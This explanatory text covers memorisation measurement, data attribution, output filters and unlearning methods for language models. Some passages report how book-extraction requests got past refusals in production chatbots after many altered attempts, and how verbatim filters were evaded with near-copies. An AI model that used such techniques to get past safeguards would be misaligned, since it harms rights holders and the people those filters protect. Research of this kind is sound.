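Researchers often summarise a test's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random outside text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to measure how well the thorough version of the test can work. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models saw each example once, as is common in large training runs. It reached 0.74 for a small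 model that went through half as much data twice.

Shi and colleagues tried 18 tests on OLMo 2, matching the training texts with outside texts of similar date, quality and vocabulary. The best tests averaged 0.68, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. Scores varied greatly with the type of data. The more effective tests averaged 0.90 on one set of worked mathematics solutions but 0.50 on scientific papers. Without the matching, some scores changed by as much as 0.42, some rising and others falling. A high score may therefore depend more on the choice of comparison texts than on the model.

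Zhang and colleagues argue that no membership test of this kind can prove that a commercial model trained on an ordinary text. To convince a judge, the text's owner would have to show that the result would be unlikely if the model had never seen the text. That requires training models without it, and an outsider has neither the rest of the data nor the money to do so. A newspaper could compare how well the model predicts its old articles with how well it predicts ones published after the model's training ended, but the model may do worse on the newer articles only because they mention new events.

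Unpublished drafts don't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had drawn the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to one about Leo Osborne, because the web is full of pages about Harry Potter.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue more optimistically in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the tests do work on large language models if the tester pools the weak signals from many documents. This could help a publisher with thousands of articles, though not a person with one web page. But pooling doesn't answer the objection about comparisons. If the comparison articles differ systematically from the suspect ones, adding more articles only makes a spurious difference look more certain. The result of a membership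 test may be a good reason to ask a developer to search its data, but it shouldn't decide a lawsuit by itself.

Owners who plan ahead can get better evidence that a model trained on their text. Before publishing a page, an owner can pick a meaningless string at random from 1,000 candidates and put it in the page. If nobody has copied the string elsewhere, a model that never trained on the page has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ranking it as the most likely of the candidates. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns in the choice of words. Neither method helps with text that is already in a training set. For such text, they accept a model's reproduction of a long and distinctive passage as evidence.

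### Measuring memorised text

Whether a model can reproduce a passage is a matter of degree. A tester gives the model the text that comes just before the passage and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each correct next token. Multiplying them gives the probability that the whole passage comes out word for word:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model assigns each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it generates the whole passage about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). At 0.9 per token, the rate falls to about 0.5%, or roughly once in 200 attempts. A tester can calculate these rates without repeated sampling, because a single run of the model over the text gives every token's probability.

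In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models with published weights. The books came from Books3, a file-sharing collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. The researchers chose half at random and the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, using 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. A target counted as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, or an average of about 87% per token.

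Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were striking exceptions. The table shows the share of each of two novels that lies in passages with a probability of at least 1%. All three models had trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | 25.48% | 0.27% |
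| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that the researchers could generate nearly the whole book from its first few words. It had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, although only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 met the 0.1% threshold. Orwell's publisher therefore couldn't learn from a developer's low average whether the model had memorised *1984*.

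The researchers also ran the measurement on books published in 2025, which the Llama models couldn't have memorised because they were trained earlier. The only hits were copyright notices and popular quotations. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study of fine-tuned models for lacking a clean control of this kind. Without one, readers can't tell how much of the study's headline figure is due to false positives.

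*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, a 2026 follow-up by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, makes such controls part of the definition. A passage counts as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than comparable text it never saw. This control matters more for short passages. OLMo 2 completed 7.5% of 10-token passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but also about 1.8% of those from newer articles, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token passages, the rate for newer articles was close to zero.

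For books, they compared each title with a later one by the same author. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Much of that would never appear in practice, because a passage can count as memorised even if its probability is 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, producing such a passage would take longer than the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book was in passages the model would almost certainly produce within 100,000 attempts. Counting near-copies raises this to 18.7%, and *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also reports substantially more memorisation when they are included.

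A developer that only wants to stop the model from reciting the novel can focus on the 12% or 19%, but one that has promised to remove the novel has to address all 68.5%, and perhaps more, since a low probability doesn't show that the model retained nothing. Courts have to decide whether weights like these are legally a copy of the book.

### Tracing an answer to its causes

A developer who sees a bad answer may want to know which training items caused it. A text search may miss them if the answer doesn't repeat their wording. Data attribution estimates how much each item influenced the answer. The direct way to measure an item's influence would be to retrain the model without it and see what changes, but nobody can do that for each of billions of documents.

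Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model. In simplified form, the version that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) examine in *Under the Influence* is

influence of item z on answer a = (slope of the loss on a) × (curvature)⁻¹ × (slope of the loss on z)

Each slope is a list with one number per weight. If the two lists point in similar directions, a training step on z would also have raised the probability of a. The curvature term corrects for how sharply the loss bends in different directions. It involves every pair of weights, so for large models researchers can only approximate it.

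The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. Because training involves chance, existing methods can rate the same example as critical in one run and irrelevant in the next, according to *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025). And as with Feldman's memorisation score, each of a thousand pages that repeat a claim may score close to zero, even though together they are the entire cause of the answer.

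Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions of influence functions on small models. They removed every sentence containing a certain fact or grammatical construction and retrained, to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions picked out the same sentences when applied to the original model. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or construction. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 top-ranked in only 30 to 55% of cases.

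*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that no attribution method was best at every task and that simpler techniques were sometimes competitive. The best method in *DataDignity* (2026) placed the source document among its top ten suggestions 52.2% of the time, up from 37.3%. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call attribution a "fundamental open problem". Attribution can suggest documents for a person to check, but it is too unreliable to show that a forget set is complete or to divide licence fees among authors.

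### When the developer kept no records

A developer that deletes its training data to resolve a complaint about pirated books also destroys the best evidence of what it used. If an author brings it a novel, the developer can still use the model's weights to measure how much of the text the model has memorised. A high result shows that the text was in the data in some form, but not how many copies there were or where they came from.

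A low result shows even less, because a model can train on a page and still give no sign of it on any test. So the developer can't honestly tell Susan that it never had her page. It may be able to download old snapshots of the web again, but unless it knows which filters and samples it applied, it can't tell which pages reached the model. Without the original data, it also can't produce a true retrained baseline, so it has nothing exact to compare an unlearned model with.

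Some facts about training data were never in the weights, so no test of a model can show whether a speaker of te reo Māori agreed to a recording, or which worker in Nairobi labelled a passage and how much they were paid. If the records of these facts are gone, the developer may not know whom to ask for permission or whom to pay.

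## Blocking outputs with filters and refusals

A developer that can't find every page with Susan's phone number can still try to keep the number out of its chatbot's answers. Some methods check the model's output, and others make the model less likely to produce the number.

### How the methods work

A matching filter compares the model's output with an index of protected passages. GitHub's Copilot filter, for example, withholds a suggestion if roughly 150 characters of it match public code. GitHub hasn't published the exact mechanism, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built their own filter, MemFree, for models trained on a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. They describe it in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022).

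Before the model outputs each token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a ten-token run in the index. If it would, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. No indexed run can then appear word for word, and the user still gets an answer.

Searching 800 gigabytes at every token would be far too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that contains no readable text. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. Several formulas turn each protected run into positions in the row, and the program sets the bits there to one. To check a new run, the program calculates that run's positions. If any of those bits is zero, the run is certainly not in the index. If all of them are one, it probably is, but other runs may have set the same bits. The filter therefore never misses a protected run but occasionally blocks one that isn't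 protected.

Ippolito and colleagues shrank the index from 40.5 to 1.6 gigabytes by leaving out runs that weren't repeated in the data, because models memorise repeated text most. If Susan's number is on only one page, though, the smaller index would leave it out unless someone added it by hand.

A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, can catch material that has no fixed wording. It gives each answer a score, such as how likely the answer is to contain someone's medical details, and the developer blocks answers that score above a chosen threshold. The detector that OpenAI built with the Kenyan workers' labels was a classifier. A blocklist is a much simpler filter that stops any answer containing certain strings, such as a person's name.

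Developers can also put instructions in the system prompt, text that the product adds to every conversation without showing it to the user. Microsoft's Bing Chat had an instruction not to reply with content that violates copyright in books, news articles or song lyrics. ChatGPT's instructions for generating images apparently ruled out imitating the style of artists whose latest work was made after 1912, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. Such an instruction makes a refusal more likely but does not guarantee one.

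Refusal training adjusts the model's weights so that it tends to refuse requests for protected material. The developer collects such requests, pairs each with a refusal, and continues training until the model gives refusals a high probability. Another version shows the model two answers to the same request and trains it to favour the one people preferred. The model can still output a memorised passage when a request looks different from the training examples.

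### The error arithmetic

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, and 100 of them contain protected text. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would let five protected answers through and block about 10,000 harmless ones. Only 95 of the roughly 10,095 blocked answers, or fewer than 1%, would contain protected text.

The filter is accurate on each kind of answer, but harmless answers outnumber protected ones by about 100,000 to one. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row of this table repeats the example, and the rates in all three rows are invented.

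| Threshold | Protected answers caught | Harmless answers blocked | Protected answers that get through | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.001% (about 100) | 20 | 44% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% (about 10,000) | 5 | 0.9% |
| Low | 99% | 1% (about 100,000) | 1 | 0.1% |

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the protected text is a song lyric, 20 leaks a day may be preferable to 100,000 puzzled users. If it is the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, a single leak may be too many. In the middle row, a block is also very weak evidence that a user was trying to copy something, so a developer shouldn't suspend accounts because of one.

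A matching filter blocks only matches that reach a set length. MemFree, which sets that length at ten tokens, blocks some common phrases of that length. A filter set at 150 characters lets through passages shorter than that, including Susan's 12-character number.

The daily totals also don't show how likely one persistent user is to succeed. If each attempt to extract a passage has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

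### What gets past the filters

Ippolito and colleagues said verbatim filters give a false sense of security because near-copies get through. With its filter on, Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. When the researchers wrote the variable names in French, Copilot produced the same function with French names. Even without such changes to the prompt, its output sometimes passed the filter because it contained a small spelling mistake or different spacing.

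MemFree had the same weakness. It forces the model to change perhaps one token in every ten, and the model can then return to the original passage. A model that can't write "and" may write "&" instead. Changing a digit in a phone number makes it useless to a stranger, but adding a space does not. When the researchers counted near-copies as well as exact ones, they found up to twice as much memorised text, though they warned that their measure of a near-copy was imprecise.

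Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, compared several of these methods on a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on news articles. They scored each method by how often its output differed more from the original article than the output of another method picked at random. The unprotected model scored 19.6%, MemFree 24.8% and a system prompt 54.1%. In another test, a model ten times larger had the articles in its prompt, as a chatbot does after a web search, and MemFree scored 62.8% against the system prompt's 28.4%. Neither method stopped all copying in either test, and a developer can't assume that the method that works better in one product will also work better in another.

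Both methods also made the smaller model worse at answering factual questions about the articles, although copyright doesn't protect facts. Its score fell from 40.5 to 36.2 with MemFree and to 33.4 with the system prompt. Preference optimisation, a training technique that can also teach refusals, scored highest against copying, at 66.2%. But it cut the factual score to 28.3 and roughly halved the model's score on a general conversation test.

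Commercial chatbots have several safeguards at once. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested in August and September 2025 whether four of them would still reproduce books. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied and produced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first but complied after many altered versions of the request. Claude took 258 attempts and then produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts, produced the first chapter, about 4% of the book, and then refused to continue.

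These figures come from the most successful settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the four products. Most of the experiments with other books yielded 10% or less. The models are old, but Ahmed and colleagues found that their method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after they had told the companies. GPT-4.1's result shows that a refusal can protect most of a book even after someone has got past it once. The protection also depends on who is asking, because few ordinary readers would send thousands of garbled requests for a chapter they could borrow from a library, while a program can do so easily.

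A model can also copy more than wording. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had learned to recite passages almost perfectly. Further training brought exact matches down to zero, but the usual measures of overlapping text are little help in judging whether the new answers still copy the characters, plot or invented world. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) pairs a large model with a much smaller one to limit literal copying, and in a small experiment it also reduced the copying of characters. The researchers had to switch off one component aimed at literal copying because it could make the text less fluent. They also note that news articles can usually share people and events without a problem, because these are facts. A filter that suits novels may therefore be wrong for journalism.

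### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In 2023 ChatGPT falsely claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood had in fact been a whistleblower. TechSpot reports that he threatened to sue, and that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements and block his name.

The wider public noticed such blocks in late 2024, when users found that the name "David Mayer" made ChatGPT stop with an error message. They soon found that the names of Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect. 404 Media reported that typing one of the names at any point ended the conversation, and that nobody could tell which David Mayer was meant. ChatGPT had linked Turley, a law professor, to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened. He said he had never threatened to sue and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

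The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false claim about Hood, but it also stopped ChatGPT from saying that he was the whistleblower, or anything about other people named Brian Hood. It applied only in the ChatGPT apps. Willison (2024) noted that OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models, was unaffected. ZME Science reported that the "David Mayer" block disappeared in less than a day, while the other names stayed blocked.

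Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, asked OpenAI to correct or erase the wrong date of birth that ChatGPT kept giving for him. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about him, according to *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) by noyb, the privacy organisation Schrems founded. Noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of an unnamed public figure, and Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. A public figure has good reason to refuse a block on all information about him. But a filter for the date alone would have to recognise every way of expressing it, including a statement of his age, and block it only when the answer was about him.

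Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint asking the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model, and suggesting a fine. By then ChatGPT searched the web when someone asked who a person was, and it no longer produced the false story about Holmen, as noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges. OpenAI said that the case concerned an earlier version. The complaint is now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

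Noyb objects that the false information may still be in the system, where data protection law also applies to it, and that only retraining could make Holmen certain it is gone. However, Jansen points out that such statements are new inventions rather than copies of errors in the training data. If no document accused Holmen of murder, a developer retraining the model would have nothing to leave out, and the new model might invent something else about him. In Dorian's case, by contrast, the accusers had posted their claims online. For an invented story, changing what the product outputs is probably the most direct repair. Holmen can't easily check whether OpenAI did this, though, because the company, according to noyb, doesn't comply with the right of access to personal data.

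### Limits that better filters would not remove

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets them without the developer's filters and system prompt. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, users downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in one month. Refusal training remains in the weights, but further training can weaken it, even unintentionally. Filters and refusals for published weights therefore depend on the goodwill and care of everyone who uses the weights.

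A filter also needs information about whatever it blocks. To stop pictures of Spider-Man, it has to recognise him. Bogen and colleagues say that this probably requires training it on pictures of him, so a developer that had deleted every such picture would need some of them back. This is a more serious problem for people who want a company to hold no information about them. A Bloom filter helps a little because it contains no readable text, but someone who obtained it could still test guesses against it. Even a secret blocklist can reveal who is on it. Users worked out ChatGPT's list by trying names, and the press then repeated the false claims about Hood and Turley when explaining the list.

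There is no formula that a filter could use to decide whether an output infringes copyright. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) explains that an output infringes under American law if its maker had access to the work, the output is substantially similar to the work's protected expression, and no defence such as fair use applies. An exact match doesn't prove infringement by itself, since a book review may lawfully quote a paragraph. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) adds that replacing every word with a synonym doesn't necessarily avoid infringement if the text still follows the details of a plot.

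Courts judge similarity case by case, and their tests are partly subjective. Copying a colour scheme may be a problem with one picture but not with another. Bogen and colleagues add that a method that suppresses copies of one image of Mickey Mouse may fail on a different image of him. A broader filter would catch more copies, but it would also block parodies and, when the protected character is a superhero in red and blue, other superheroes in those colours. Better classifiers can come closer to what a typical judge would decide, but judges disagree about fair use.

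A filter also can't control what people do with an output that looks harmless, because the output can be the same whether its use is innocent or harmful. Someone who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it at home is unlikely to be liable for infringement, but someone who prints it on T-shirts may well be. Similarly, a chatbot may write a friendly birthday message to Susan without any sign that the user plans to trick her into giving out her number.

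### Where blocking is enough

Suppression can still be a good choice for the problems it fits. A developer can block a name or a passage within hours of a complaint, and remove the block just as quickly if it was a mistake. The simpler methods also have little effect on speed. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a system prompt didn't slow the model at all and MemFree slowed it by 1 to 8%. A more elaborate method, which steers the model away from protected passages as it writes, cut the speed by almost half.

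Filters can also block outputs that no change to the training data could prevent. A chatbot that searches the web can copy a news article published this morning, and a filter can catch that copy the same way it would catch a memorised one.

Suppression has some legal precedent. In 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from people in the EU, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data. In January 2025 a US court approved an agreement between Anthropic and Concord Music Group that requires Anthropic to maintain guardrails against infringing outputs while their lawsuit continues.

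Suppression can fully fix the problem if the only harm comes from a hosted product's outputs and the developer keeps control of the weights, as with the medical chatbot with the outdated dosage. The filter still has to catch the dose whether it is stated in milligrams, in tablets or in another language, so the developer should test it on all of these, and again after each update.

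## Unlearning: changing the weights of a trained model

A filter leaves the model's weights unchanged. To remove the accusation against Dorian from the weights without retraining from scratch, a developer has to train the existing model a little further. This is called approximate unlearning. The developer picks texts to forget (the forget set) and texts to keep, then briefly trains the model with a single formula that aims both to push it away from the forget set and to preserve everything else. Afterward, the developer checks what else has changed.

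### Choosing what to forget and what to keep

For Dorian, the forget set would be the posts that accused him, perhaps rewritten as questions and answers to match how people will ask about him. The retain set is in theory all the other training data, but going through trillions of tokens again would use the compute that unlearning is meant to save, so developers use a sample.

Many experiments use TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it unlearn two, ten or twenty of the authors. No web page mentions these people, so the researchers know exactly where the model learned about them. They can also produce a retrained baseline with little compute by repeating the fine-tuning without the chosen authors. A developer whose model learned about Dorian from the web has neither advantage.

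The choice is harder when the target is a subject rather than a set of records. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tried to make models unlearn knowledge that could help with biological and cyber attacks. For biology, the forget set was relevant research papers, and the researchers collected harmless texts on the same subjects as a retain set. Their method worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles as the retain set, because the related texts retaught the model some of the unwanted knowledge. However, a retain set further from the target does less to protect neighbouring knowledge.

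### Gradient ascent

The simplest method reverses the sign in the ordinary training step, so that the loss on the forget set goes up instead of down:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × slope of the loss on the forget set

Raising the loss on the text is meant to roughly undo the training steps that lowered it. One problem is that the loss has no ceiling, so the program can keep raising it however unlikely the text has become. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token, so it is about 0.7 when that probability is one in two, 4.6 at one in a hundred and 13.8 at one in a million.

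Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain the effect of gradient ascent using a simple classifier. The push on the right answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. This suits ordinary training, where the push fades as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent lowers p, so the push grows, from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.999 when p is 0.001. The method therefore pushes hardest on text the model has already stopped producing, and it keeps changing weights that also help produce other text.

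Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. When they made a 7-billion-parameter model unlearn two TOFU authors, its resemblance to the retrained baseline peaked at the sixth training step and then fell drastically. Stopping at the peak would help, but its timing varied from case to case with no clear pattern. Models that unlearn for too long repeat words or write gibberish.

Unlearning also fails to match the retrained baseline if it pushes the probability too low. A model never trained on Susan's page would give each unknown digit of her number very roughly a one in ten chance. If the unlearned model gives the correct digits a much lower chance than that, her page is still affecting its output.

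Developers therefore usually add a retain term:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

In this formula, the forget loss is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, and λ sets the weight of the retain loss. The retain loss can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so that each step moves the model away from the forget set and towards the retain set, or it can penalise any change in the model's predictions on the retain set. Both versions protect material that resembles the retain set, but neither limits how far training can raise the model's loss on the forget set. In the same two-author test, gradient ascent with a retain term also peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed.

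### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade once the model has moved away from the text. Zhang and colleagues derived it from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They kept only the rejected ones, which here are the answers in the forget set. Let r be the new probability of an answer divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss is the average over the forget set of

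(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

and the resulting update is the gradient ascent update with each example multiplied by

weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The developer sets β, which controls how quickly the weight falls:

| New probability ÷ old probability (r) | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

With β = 1, an answer that has become ten times less likely gets less than a fifth of the original push. As β approaches zero, each answer's weight approaches 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the classifier's parameters a distance proportional to the number of steps, while with NPO the distance still grows, but only with the logarithm of that number.

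Since r compares the probabilities of whole answers, small changes per token compound with length. If each token in a 50-token passage becomes only 10% less likely, r is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. With β = 1 the weight is then already down to 0.01, although no single token's probability has changed much. With β = 0.1 the weight would still be 0.74. SimNPO, a later variant, adjusts for length and drops the comparison with the old model.

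NPO uses the same retain term as gradient ascent, but in NPO the term can also improve forgetting, in addition to protecting other knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, the model came closer to the retrained baseline on the forget set. They suspect that the retain term preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, which leaves a fluent answer with the wrong details. Raising the weight to 5 made the forgetting worse.

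A retrained model would also give a fluent wrong answer about a fictitious author. Such an answer might not satisfy Dorian, because a model that has lost the fraud story could generate another one about him. A developer in his case would probably want the model to respond that it doesn't know, even if that differs from what a retrained model would do.

### Representation misdirection

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method from *The WMDP Benchmark*, works on these activations instead of on the model's answers. Before training starts, the program picks a random direction u and keeps it fixed. For every token t in the forget set it then computes

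forget loss = ‖new activations(t) − c × u‖²

which is the squared distance between the activations and a far-off point in that direction. The number c sets how far off the point is. In a toy model with two activations, u might be (0.6, 0.8) and c might be 10, so the target is (6, 8). Activations of (1, 2) would give a loss of 5² + 6² = 61, and training would push them towards (6, 8). Later layers have trouble processing such large and meaningless values, so the model loses the thread when the text is about the unwanted subject.

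The retain term does the opposite for harmless text:

retain loss = ‖new activations(t) − old activations(t)‖²

The retain loss keeps activations on the retain set close to their values before unlearning. The program averages both losses over tokens, multiplies the retain loss by a weight, and adds the two. It updates only three layers, which saves memory.

The random direction has to stay the same throughout unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a related method that uses a random vector as its target. With a fixed vector, the model's score on the dangerous questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. With a new vector at every step, successive updates pulled in conflicting directions and the model didn't unlearn.

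RMU itself brought three models close to guessing at little cost to their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Biology questions, before → after | Cyber questions, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

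RMU's formula doesn't refer to a retrained model. A model that had never been trained on the biology papers would lack the knowledge in them, but its activations wouldn't move towards a random point whenever the subject came up. RMU therefore disables knowledge, which suits preventing misuse better than it suits an author who wants a book's influence removed.

### What the methods do well

All three methods take little computation compared with retraining. Zhang and colleagues ran their TOFU experiments on two graphics processors. In the main tests, they made ten passes over a forget set of at most a few hundred questions. Unlike an output filter, unlearning changes the weights, so the change stays with the model when someone downloads it and doesn't delay the answers.

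On plain questions, the results can be very good. TOFU's main score, forget quality, comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's answers to the forget set differ from the retrained model's. A score above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference, which is weaker than showing that the two are the same. When Zhang and colleagues had a model unlearn 5% of the authors, only NPO and its variants passed that threshold. At 10%, only NPO with an ordinary retain loss passed while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With a much heavier weight on the retain loss, it passed even at 90%.

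*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on the same 3-billion-parameter model. Several methods that change the weights scored above 0.91, while two that only add material to the prompt fell to almost zero as the forget set grew. Questions in seven other languages recovered little from the models with changed weights (measured leakage was about 3%), but prompts designed to extract the facts recovered most of them.

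### Damage to other knowledge

*PreUnlearn* (2026) sorts the effects of unlearning into three layers: the intended loss of the target, the unintended loss of closely related knowledge, and the unintended loss of knowledge about unrelated subjects.

Unlearning does the most damage to related knowledge. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how close each retained item was to the forget set in the model's activations and compared the model's answers before and after unlearning. The closer the item was, the more the model's answer worsened. The paper proposes showing the model retained items close to the forget set more often during unlearning. For Dorian, those might be accurate pages about his employer or about other people who share his name. But the WMDP researchers' experience with related texts suggests that these pages need to be chosen carefully, or they will teach the model the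 story again.

A developer can miss this damage by testing only broad subjects. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) therefore uses a language model to write harmless questions from the keywords in each forgotten text. If the forget set contains instructions to mix two chemicals into a bomb, the questions might be about the ordinary uses of either chemical, or about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. The questions are open-ended because picking the right option out of four is easier than writing a coherent paragraph, so multiple-choice tests can overstate how much a model has kept.

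General damage to a model does not show that unlearning has removed the unwanted knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* compared RMU with older methods, including SCRUB and LLMU. SCRUB lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score only moderately, from 58.1% to 51.2%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 7.33 to 1.43. LLMU lowered the MT-Bench score to 1.00 and MMLU to 44.7%, yet the model still answered 59.5% of the dangerous biology questions correctly, compared with 63.7% before.

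A badly damaged model can still score well on forgetting. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* ("Delete the chat history, and has the model really forgotten?"), reports on work led by Shi Zenglin at Hefei University of Technology. His team applied an existing unlearning method to a model that answers questions about pictures. The model repeated one word over and over when asked which city a person lived in, and gave the same word when asked about the hair colour visible in a photograph. It would have scored well on a test that counted only leaked secrets, so the team scores coherence separately.

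### Many requests in sequence

Unlearning requests may arrive at different times, such as Susan's in March, Dorian's in April and a publisher's in May. Most methods were designed for a single forget set, and rerunning them for each request does cumulative damage to the model.

In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran up to 300 unlearning requests in a row, covering invented personal details, copyrighted-style text and harmful content. The table gives scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after the last request. The top row shows scores for a model trained only on the retain set.

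| Method | Llama-3-8B: MMLU | Llama-3-8B: GSM8K | Qwen3-14B: MMLU | Qwen3-14B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the retain set only | 66.0 | 58.8 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 0.0 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 58.4 | 50.8 | 72.1 | 57.9 |
| NPO with a retain term | 61.2 | 53.0 | 76.5 | 73.1 |
| FIT | 65.6 | 57.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |

Gradient ascent reduced the Llama model to chance accuracy on MMLU and left it unable to solve any of the mathematics problems. NPO did much better, but it still lowered Qwen's mathematics score by 27 points without a retain term and by almost 12 with one.

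Part of the reason is that requests overlap. If a hundred people ask a developer to remove their telephone numbers, the texts share phrases such as "phone number is", and each round of unlearning makes the model a little less likely to produce those common words. FIT, the method Xu and colleagues propose, skips passages that repeat earlier requests, unless leaving them out would noticeably change the loss. It then chooses a harsher or gentler unlearning method for each request and updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most to that request.

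FIT's results also show how much a general benchmark can miss. On Llama, it lost less than half a point on MMLU. But on a scale where 1 means matching the model trained only on the retain set, it scored 0.71 for the retained texts and 0.73 for the forgotten ones, so it was some way from that baseline on the material the experiment was about.

Models that handle pictures have the same problem. In *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a model treated with the best existing sequential method scored 76.7% on general questions about images after 20 requests, but 48.0% after 100. The paper's own method, which merges models, scored 28.8 points higher after 100 requests, level with the original model. *ICU-Bench* (2026) found that forgetting the material in the current request is generally easier than keeping earlier material forgotten. A developer who tests only the latest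 deletion could therefore tell Dorian that his story is gone without noticing that Susan's number has come back.

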